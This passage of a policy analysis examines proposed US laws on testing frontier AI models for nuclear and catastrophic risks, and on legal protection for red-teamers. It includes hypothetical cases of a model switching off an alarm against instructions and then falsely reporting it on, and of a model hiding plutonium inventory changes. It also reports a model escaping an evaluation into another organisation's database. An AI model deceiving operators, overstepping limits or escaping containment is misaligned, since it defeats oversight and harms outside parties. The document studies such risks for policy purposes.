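The House definition could still become part of a legal requirement. Lieu and Obernolte would put it in section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which already contains a widely used definition of "artificial intelligence". S. 3952 and Warner's bill both cite the section for that definition. If H.R. 8516 became law, a later Congress could require red-teaming and cite the same section to define it. Companies would then have a financial reason to argue about what counts as a controlled environment.

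## The ATOMIC Act and the AI nuclear incident

The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, H.R. 9965, would assign the NNSA to test the largest AI models for nuclear risk and would require their developers to cooperate. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, introduced it on July 27, 2026. Testers would look for anything that could lead to an "AI nuclear incident", a new legal term that covers some events that hurt nobody and involve no nuclear material.

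The bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee as the House entered its August recess, before the text was available, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). It appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. The details below come from the sponsors' press releases and Deseret News's description of the text, not the text itself. The two accounts differ on which developers the bill covers.

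### What the NNSA would do

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. The Energy Department's national laboratories would test whether models produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass safety guardrails, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI*, 2026). The seven-year programme would also develop containment protocols, ways to reduce the risks, and technical standards.

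Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, called the planned research "red teaming", which Deseret News explained as a search for flaws, vulnerabilities, undesirable behaviour and other dangerous capabilities. Neither the newspaper nor the sponsors quote a definition from the bill. The newspaper's description suits nuclear testing better than the definitions in S. 3952 and H.R. 8516, which do not mention capabilities. The list of AI nuclear incidents narrows the search, so undesirable behaviour such as insulting users would not be relevant to this programme.

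Developers would have to provide secure access to their models and enough technical information for a meaningful evaluation. The sponsors promise "strong protections" for trade secrets without describing them. These protections would matter because competitors could also use the information. For example, the NNSA could check a list of a model's training data for declassified reports on weapons, but a competitor could use the same list to build a similar model.

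The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year on the trends, capabilities and risks it had seen, and on whether new laws were necessary, then send annual updates. The sponsors do not mention a public version, which would have to omit any finding that contained Restricted Data.

It is less clear what would happen to a developer that refused to take part, or to a model that did badly. Deseret News reported that Maloy wants the laboratories to test models before the public gets them, but neither the newspaper nor the sponsors mention a ban on release or a fine. Among the bill's supporters, Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio said of the testing, "That's not putting guardrails on it", and left guardrails for a later discussion in Congress. Caprio's description fits the known provisions better, because if the NNSA found that a model gave real help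 with a weapon, this would apparently lead only to advice to the developer and a passage in a report to Congress.

The NNSA may also struggle to test AI models quickly. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a federal grant of about $28.4 million to the agency, made partly because its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The money must cover three projects, including a wildfire monitoring system.

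### Which developers the bill covers

According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill covers only the largest developers of advanced AI, and a developer must have invested at least $2 billion in the technology within five years. Deseret News reported that a developer must have either invested $2 billion or used an enormous amount of computing power. The two versions differ for companies that meet only one condition. A bank that had spent $3 billion on AI without training a large model would be covered under the newspaper's version but not the sponsors', as would a start-up that had trained a very large model for $500 million.

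The sponsors are probably right, and investing $2 billion would not by itself make a developer subject to the Act. The bank would have no advanced model for the NNSA to test. The ATOMIC Act also closely resembles a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, which covers anyone who develops a sufficiently large model, regardless of spending. Maloy and Jacobs seem to have added the $2 billion minimum to spare smaller companies.

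Deseret News also reported that a model counts as advanced if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations *per second*. This is almost certainly a mistake for 10²⁶ operations in total. Biden's 2023 order made owners report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, and it would take a million such clusters to reach 10²⁶ a second, so a per-second threshold would cover nobody. S. 2938 uses nearly the same phrase, a "quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations, with no mention of seconds.

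The newspaper said OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have probably used that much computing power. Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, so at least two of the five companies may not have had a covered model when Maloy and Jacobs introduced the bill.

### The five kinds of AI nuclear incident

Deseret News lists five kinds of event that the bill would call an AI nuclear incident. The examples in this table are invented:

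| Kind of incident | Example | Must anything happen beyond the model's own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical information or help that "may likely serve" someone unlawfully seeking a nuclear weapon or nuclear material | A model drafts a false export declaration for enrichment equipment | No |
| Generating Restricted Data | A model states a secret fact about weapon design | No |
| Loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities | A model locks a plant's operators out of their own control system | Yes, on the ordinary reading |
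| A foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to a system, manipulates it or interferes with it | A foreign spy agency tampers with a model used at a nuclear site | Yes, but no damage is necessary |
| Scheming related to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles | A model hides from its operators that it has altered an inventory of plutonium | No |

The clause on technical help covers getting nuclear material as well as designing a weapon, which makes sense if getting the material is harder. The clause is also easier to apply to smuggling than California's SB 53, which requires "expert-level assistance".

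The obvious meaning of the clause on loss of control is that people lose control of a weapon or a plant, but it could have another. S. 2938 uses "loss-of-control scenario" for an AI system that departs from its instructions or escapes oversight. If Maloy and Jacobs borrowed that sense, a model that merely ignored an instruction while working at a nuclear plant could cause an AI nuclear incident, even if the plant ran normally.

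The clause on foreign access is the least clear because the newspaper's summary refers to "such a system" without identifying it. If the phrase means an AI model, the clause concerns computer security at least as much as the model's behaviour. A laboratory could question a model at length without learning how easily a spy could break into the building where the developer keeps it.

The list mostly omits bad advice in a military crisis. A model that urged a president to launch a nuclear strike would not be helping anyone use a weapon unlawfully if the president had the authority to order the strike. Nor would it be scheming if it gave its honest reasons. The laboratories may examine such advice anyway, because the sponsors want them to test for unpredictable behaviour in high-stakes environments.

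### How this differs from a "nuclear incident"

The Atomic Energy Act already defines a "nuclear incident" as an occurrence that causes injury, illness, death or loss of property through the radioactive, toxic, explosive or other hazardous properties of nuclear material. The Act uses the term mainly in its rules on who pays after an accident.

Jacobs had something like the older meaning in mind when presenting the bill, saying "No one wants another Three-Mile Island". A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979 after equipment failed and its operators misread what was happening. Under the ATOMIC Act, by contrast, a paragraph of text could count as an AI nuclear incident even if no one had read it yet.

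Including outputs makes sense because the NNSA's tests would be of little use if it could record a problem only after somebody had built a weapon. But the word "incident" is ambiguous. If the first yearly report counted 40 AI nuclear incidents, a member of Congress who saw only the total couldn't tell whether they were 40 break-ins at nuclear plants or 40 answers to one physicist's questions on a secure computer.

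Using "incident" for both test outputs and real events could also cause problems in later laws. Congress could cite the ATOMIC Act's definition in a law that requires companies to report every AI nuclear incident within a day, or makes them pay for the consequences. A definition that does little harm as a guide for testers could then impose duties on companies for outputs that had hurt nobody. It would be better to call an output a "finding" and keep "incident" for something that happens outside a test.

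### Three harmless cases

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how centrifuges enrich uranium, and the chatbot gives a textbook explanation. The explanation is not Restricted Data, because the government declassified the basic principle long ago. Whether it counts as technical help depends on how one reads the odd phrase "may likely serve". If the emphasis is on "likely", the explanation does not count, since hardly anyone who asks such a question is building a weapon. If "may" is enough, almost any true statement about enrichment could count.

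Other legislators have dealt with this problem by excluding information that people can get elsewhere. California's law does this, as does a July draft of another House bill, U.S. Congress' *The Frontier Act* (2026), which excludes information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Deseret News mentions no such exclusion in the ATOMIC Act. Such an exclusion would protect the student's textbook answer, but it should cover only individual facts, not new combinations of them.

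In the second case, a doctoral student asks for help with a calculation in plasma physics. The model works it out from published papers, and the result happens to match a fact that is still secret. Neither the student nor the developer can know this. Deseret News summarises the Restricted Data clause as requiring no bad intent, no knowledge and no harm. On that reading, the answer would be an AI nuclear incident as soon as the model produced it. A wrong answer might not be one, but only someone with a clearance could tell the difference.

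The NNSA would want to know that a model can work out a secret fact from public sources. But it would be unfair to blame a developer for failing to block an answer that the developer's staff could not recognise as secret. The strict definition does little harm as long as the only consequence is an entry in the test results, but it would do much more if Congress later added a fine.

In the third case, testers connect a model to a replica of a reactor's control system and tell it never to switch off an alarm. The model switches the alarm off to finish its task sooner, then reports that it is on. Nobody is in danger because there is no reactor. But the model has deceived its operators about something related to a nuclear facility, which is probably scheming if a replica counts as a facility.

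*The Frontier Act* excludes this kind of deception from its list of "critical safety incidents" if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. In *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, Sweezy reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act goes further and excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Sweezy points out that the bill would therefore not have applied to the event its supporters cite, in which an OpenAI model crossed several security boundaries during an evaluation and reached another organisation's live database.

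The wider exclusion is a mistake, because a model that escapes a test can do real damage. The narrower one is better, though it should also depend on whether the deception stayed inside the test. If the ATOMIC Act has no exclusion, it covers too much, because each successful test by its own testers would count as an "incident".

### The Senate bill with fines

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The text, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has similar machinery to the ATOMIC Act but covers more harms and has penalties:

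| | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | NNSA | Energy Department |
| Who must cooperate | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that have invested $2 billion | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10²⁶ operations for commercial use |
| Harms covered | Five kinds of nuclear incident | Loss of control, weapons, critical infrastructure, scheming, and damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
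| Release without taking part | No ban reported | Banned |
| Fine | None reported | At least $1 million a day |
| Length | Seven years | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

Some definitions in S. 2938 are broad enough to cover trivial faults. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that replied in French after its operator told it to use English would qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal also ask the Energy Department to collect data on whether a model might erode "healthy labor markets", but weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of that subject.

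Maloy and Jacobs' narrower list better suits the people who would do the work, and it also fits the NNSA's legal limits. Under a federal provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency may spend its AI research and development money only to support its nuclear security missions. The agency could probably defend testing whether a model gives help with smuggled plutonium, but not testing the model's effect on wages.

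S. 2938 has stronger enforcement. Developers would have to hand over whatever the programme needed on request, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. No one could release a covered model, even as a free download, without taking part. But the bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a developer that complied could release its model without breaking this law, even after receiving a formal report that the model was dangerous.

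Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues that the fine would hurt even the largest companies and would probably stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. This is doubtful if courts impose only the minimum of $1 million a day. That comes to $365 million a year, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The European Commission could fine such a company up to 3% of its turnover. But S. 2938 sets no maximum, so a company that planned to absorb the fines would be taking a considerable risk.

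Hawley and Blumenthal also look much further ahead than the House sponsors. The Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days, including proposals for licensing and for monitoring AI hardware. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to develop options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization". The House sponsors have published nothing nearly so far-reaching, which may make their bill easier for a cautious legislator to support.

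The last action BillTrack50 (2025) lists for S. 2938 is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

### A forerunner from 2024

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had almost no chance of passing. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

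U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) includes those five risks in its definition of red-teaming. The definition begins with "structured adversarial testing efforts", lists what testers might find, and then restricts the term to those risks. Trying to make a chatbot insult people would therefore not have counted as red-teaming under S. 5616. The ATOMIC Act's nuclear focus seems to come from its list of incidents instead, so Congress could add another danger to the programme without changing the definition of red-teaming.

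Romney and the other sponsors also chose a different way to get nuclear expertise. Their bill would have required the new office to employ people who understood physics and to work with the NNSA, which would have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have reviewed models before release, and the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying risky ones. A nuclear specialist would therefore have worked inside a general AI regulator, whereas the ATOMIC Act would bring AI testing into the nuclear agency. Testing inside the nuclear agency makes it easier to use secrets, but a general regulator can more easily compare a model's nuclear risk with its other dangers before deciding whether to allow its release.

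### The sponsors' case

Maloy and Jacobs argue that the national laboratories already employ the world's leading nuclear security experts, and that Congress should use them to learn about the risks before a crisis. Maloy told Deseret News that the bill responded to people who wanted AI regulated well but not too heavily. "What we want to know is what capabilities AI has", she said. *Rep. Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI Nuclear Security*, published by her office, presents the results as information for future policy. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has endorsed the bill.

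A better argument for the bill, which its sponsors do not make, is that a statute would require the tests under any president and extend them to companies that had not volunteered. The NNSA's work with Anthropic depended on that company's consent, and President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum directing the agency to test models for nuclear risk. Even a law with no power to block a release would improve on this situation.

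The main weakness of the case is that Congress would get information without having decided what to do with it. If the first report described a model that gave substantial help with a weapon, Congress would still have to write and pass a law, and developers would have released several more models by then.

### Whether testing the largest developers covers the rest

A reporter asked Caprio whether smaller, lesser-known companies might be more likely to cause nuclear trouble. Caprio answered that many small models are trained on the larger ones, so testing the large models would effectively test the small ones. As an example, Caprio said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put millions of questions to chatbots such as Grok and Claude and recorded the answers.

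Caprio was describing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation passes on some knowledge, so if the NNSA found that none of the large models contained useful knowledge of weapon design, that would be mildly reassuring about models distilled from them. But DeepSeek also trains its models on a great deal of other text, and any developer, even a small company, could train a distilled model further on thousands of nuclear engineering papers. The resulting model could contain more knowledge of the subject than the one it was distilled from.

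The argument fails completely for safeguards. Suppose the NNSA finds that a large model contains a lot of information about obtaining nuclear material but refuses requests for it. A smaller model trained partly on its answers to ordinary chemistry and engineering questions might acquire much of the underlying knowledge without learning to refuse. The large model's good test result would give no indication of how the smaller one would behave.

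Scheming also does not carry over reliably from one model to another. It can depend on how a developer trains a model and what tools the model has, so the NNSA would have to test the smaller model itself.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The timing of a test matters more when anyone can download the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after the NNSA reports a problem, but once a company publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. S. 2938 treats an open release as deployment, so the developer must join the programme first. The ATOMIC Act's sponsors do not mention open-weight models, and a yearly report to Congress would come too late to help with one.

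It is harder to make foreign developers cooperate than to test their models. A company in China is unlikely to send its training records to an American nuclear weapons agency. S. 5616 would have covered any sufficiently large model accessible to users in the United States, wherever its developer was based, but officials would have had trouble collecting a fine from a Chinese company. If a foreign model is open-weight, however, the NNSA can download it without permission and test it on a classified computer.

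Congress could therefore close much of this gap by adding a sentence that directs the NNSA to test important downloadable models of any size from any country. Nothing the sponsors have published suggests that the bill forbids such tests, but the agency would have little reason to prioritize them if its instructions mentioned only the largest developers.

### Overlap with CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already has voluntary agreements with several of the companies that the ATOMIC Act would cover. The Energy Department and its laboratories belong to the task force that CAISI leads. The House Science Committee, which now has the ATOMIC Act, has also considered amendments to the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would give CAISI's work a basis in law. The version the committee published in June includes nuclear threats among the subjects of the voluntary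 evaluations and would bar companies located in a foreign adversary from signing up.

If Congress passed both bills, OpenAI could be legally required to discuss nuclear risk with the NNSA while also doing so voluntarily with CAISI. Companies could reasonably object to answering the same questions twice. Each extra copy of a model's weights also gives thieves another target, which works against the aim of keeping dangerous knowledge from foreign governments.

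But the two offices have different skills, so they would not be doing quite the same work. It would be sensible for the NNSA to lead the nuclear tests and for CAISI to help design them, with both using a single secure copy of the model. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided the work roughly this way. The sponsors' releases do not mention CAISI, so the two agencies might have to work out the arrangement themselves.

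## Who may test, with what access and legal protection

Testing an AI model usually requires permission. A contractor the developer has invited can ask for a version without safeguards, while a researcher who types the same prompts from a personal account may lose the account and could, in theory, be sued. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed three ways to decide who tests the largest models. Uninvited testers still depend mostly on older laws written to address hacking, film piracy and spying.

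### Three proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a model needs approval first:

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
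|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who picks them | The developer | Not reported | The government |
| Who pays them | The developer | Not reported | Presumably the government |
| Access | Records, staff, systems and unredacted documents | Not reported | Models, before internal or external use |
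| Is approval needed before release? | No | Yes | Models must meet government standards |
| Who can block a release | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on several subjects | Survive | Survive |

None of the three is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one with current backers from both parties.

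This Congress is nearly over, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. The House has been slow even with less ambitious measures. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Verifiers whom the developer hires

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside reviewer. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

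The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A verifier must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too risky, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

That last rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because developers choose which verifier to hire. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier known for being strict could lose a fifth of its possible customers if one developer avoided it. Having the regulator assign verifiers, with the developer still paying, would remove most of this problem.

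Verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, and verifiers would have to report any important limits on their access. That access is generous, but the bill does not specifically require developers to supply a model without safeguards, or verifiers to attempt any attacks. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the amount of red-teaming would depend on what the regulator accepted.

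The verifier sends its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the regulator sees it. If a report arrived on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to describe its fixes, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge them. By March 31, the developer would have to send its formal response to the regulator and publish a redacted copy of the report.

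Neither outsider can stop a release, but a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

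The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, even the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the NNSA found that a model gave dangerously good help with a nuclear weapon, it would have to persuade the commerce secretary to issue an order. Giving one official this power protects developers from conflicting orders, but the secretary would decide a nuclear question using another department's classified evidence. The only person the bill requires the secretary to consult is Commerce's own AI security official.

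A less strict draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, leaked in October, would have required no licence for evaluators and made the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

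### What happens to state laws

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of red-teaming results about catastrophic risks. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, reads this as overriding new state laws. But the bill also bars states from enforcing such requirements, so it might override existing laws in California and New York too. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

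*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the override of state laws as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The criticism had started with an earlier, much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it overrode so many state laws. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for mandatory independent audits, safety standards set by the government, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

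Trahan's revision now leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standard, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

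Hashim and colleagues think this licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already treat the administration's voluntary process almost as a licence.

A licensing rule makes the most practical difference when testers are late. Without one, a developer can release its model while a nuclear specialist is still waiting for a secure computer. A rule that blocks release until testing is done gives the developer a strong reason to provide access early, but an overworked regulator may then delay harmless models or approve models without looking closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about another proposal, whose requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

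### Government evaluators inside the company

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy propose placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards. The proposal would cover a dangerous model that a company kept for itself, which EU law may not cover.

An evaluator who works beside the engineers for months gets to know the system, as Anthropic's outside testers did, but may also come to share the engineers' view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though they would know each system less well.

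Being inside the company is less useful for nuclear testing, because even an evaluator with a clearance can't ask a question containing Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer. The company would need an approved secure room, or the evaluator would have to take a copy of the model to a national laboratory. Jacobs and Maloy also sponsor the ATOMIC Act, which would send this work to the laboratories, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not explain how the act would fit with testing inside companies.

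Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. The July FRONTIER text would hardly have been faster. Officials would have had 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have had a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

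### Private or government testers

The best argument for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well, and several competing organisations might invent better tests than a single office would. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet".

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by an industry of assessors built from scratch.

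Both arguments have some merit for AI in general, but the government has a clear advantage in testing for weapon design because it already has the secrets, the specialists and some experience of testing Claude. A private verifier could hire retired weapons designers with current clearances, and the FRONTIER Act would let it subcontract to specialists. But there are few such people, and most would have spent their careers in the same laboratories. Private testers make more sense for unclassified nuclear risks, such as false export papers or attacks on a plant's control system, which can be tested on a replica.

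The FRONTIER Act would also give licensed verifiers unusual legal protection. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would risk being sued over a nuclear disaster. The Act's version is too broad, because a careless verifier would have little to fear beyond losing its licence. It is also unclear whether a specialist subcontractor would share the immunity. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors without any such statute.

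### Testers without an invitation

Suppose a computer science student tries to make a library's chatbot reveal loan records without asking the library. The library's terms of use probably forbid this. The library can close the student's account and might sue for breach of contract. If the student opens someone else's record, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may also apply.

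The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so merely breaking a website's terms is probably not a federal crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's racist answers or explanations of how to obtain uranium may not count as security flaws in the usual sense.

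In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to protect researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers for their testing (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Since companies might favour friendly researchers, Longpre's team suggested letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

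Many companies already had programmes for outside researchers, but the companies chose who took part. A safe harbour would protect researchers whom a company would not have chosen, and who may find problems its own testers missed.

One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. This is a weak objection for tests of bias or privacy, where a company can judge people by whether they reported what they found and left other users alone. It is much stronger for tests involving weapons, because a person seeking help with a bomb and a person testing whether the model gives such help may type the same words, and someone who reports the answer afterwards still knows it. Approval before the test therefore seems necessary for weapons.

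A company's promise also binds only the company. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or waive the rights of another business whose systems a tester enters by mistake.

### The copyright request and the Latta amendment

US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already protects some security research. Researchers asked for another exemption to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour.

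The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the researchers' main problems, such as losing their accounts, came from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from the copyright rule would not have restored anyone's account. The reasoning is sound on that point, but the refusal left researchers without the legal certainty they wanted. They can ask again in the round due to finish in 2027.

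In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, proposed an amendment on sharing AI security information, which would have covered tests by any method. It does not appear to have become law. Even a good law on sharing would not be enough, because testers need legal protection while finding flaws as well as when reporting them.

### When an answer may be a nuclear secret

No company can remove the legal risk that the Atomic Energy Act creates. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to pass on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It is also a crime to try to acquire such data with intent to do either.

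A well-meaning tester who gets a correct weapons fact from a chatbot has probably committed no crime. The legal risk starts when the tester saves the transcript, shows it to colleagues and publishes the result, as good researchers normally do. The government could also ask a court to block publication, as it did with *The Progressive* in 1979.

In 1997, Energy Department regulations softened the rule for information that private people produce outside government contracts by requiring the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally that it was Restricted Data. The department made such a decision in 2001 about a laser method of enriching uranium. This safeguard is reasonable for an inventor with one process to protect, but a tester with 4,000 chatbot answers needs to know the same day which ones to secure.

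### Britain's authorised testers

The United Kingdom has faced a similar problem with images of child sexual abuse. Creating or possessing such an image is a crime there, even if a computer generated it, so a developer that tests whether its model will make one may break the law if the model does.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned to bring together experts to work out how to keep the material secure and protect the testers' wellbeing.

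The scheme legally permits particular people to do something for a particular purpose, and the same act stays illegal for everyone else. This suits dangerous material better than a general safe harbour, under which testers act first and argue later that they acted in good faith. But ministers choose the testers, so they may never approve an organisation they dislike.

### What a nuclear version would need

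Besides legal permission, a team testing AI for nuclear secrets would need an Energy Department clearance for at least some of its authorised members, and someone who knows the subject well enough to judge the answers. By contrast, a trained tester can recognise an illegal image on sight.

They would also need secure premises, with a copy of the model on computers approved for the material. Before testing starts, the government should decide whether the weights of a model that reliably produces Restricted Data are themselves Restricted Data. If they are, the developer's own engineers could be barred from accessing them.

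Record-keeping may be the hardest part. British testers could delete an illegal image once they had noted that the model made it, but nuclear testers have to keep enough detail for somebody to fix the problem and find a way to explain it to engineers who have no clearance. The NNSA's list of risk indicators is one precedent for sharing such information.

The same scheme should cover people who come across a suspicious answer during unclassified work. A promise not to prosecute anyone who reports promptly would help a great deal, because without it the safest course for a nervous employee is to tell nobody.

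### When a test harms somebody else

The debate about protecting testers changed in July 2026 with the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The harm came from an official test that OpenAI ran with full access to its own models.

Within days, lawmakers unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act that same week, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

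The July text of the FRONTIER bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident. The bill's exception for deception during tests does not cover loss of control. But the report would be confidential, and the bill does not require the developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model entered, even though that organisation needs to know first.

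Hacking law is poorly suited to this case because it generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The student at the library could be prosecuted, while a company whose test escaped by accident probably would not be. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would give companies a direct financial reason to contain their tests.

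Liability applies only after damage is done, so the riskiest tests also need rules beforehand. Before a model attacks a replica of a reactor's control system, somebody outside the project should check that the model can't reach a real network. A named person should watch the test and have the authority to stop it, and any organisation that might be affected should be warned within hours. These rules should apply to government laboratories too, because a person's security clearance doesn't show that the test computer can confine the model.

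## What a standard for red-teaming would have to measure

Two competent red teams can test the same model, with the same permission and access, and report very different results. They may assume different kinds of attacker, stop at different times or disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. If a law requires red-teaming but doesn't settle these points, the company decides them, and its choices can move the reported failure rate from near zero to above 90%.

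### The attacker and the instructions

Testers need to know which attacker they are imitating. In a nuclear test, that could be a curious student or the purchasing office of a foreign weapons programme.

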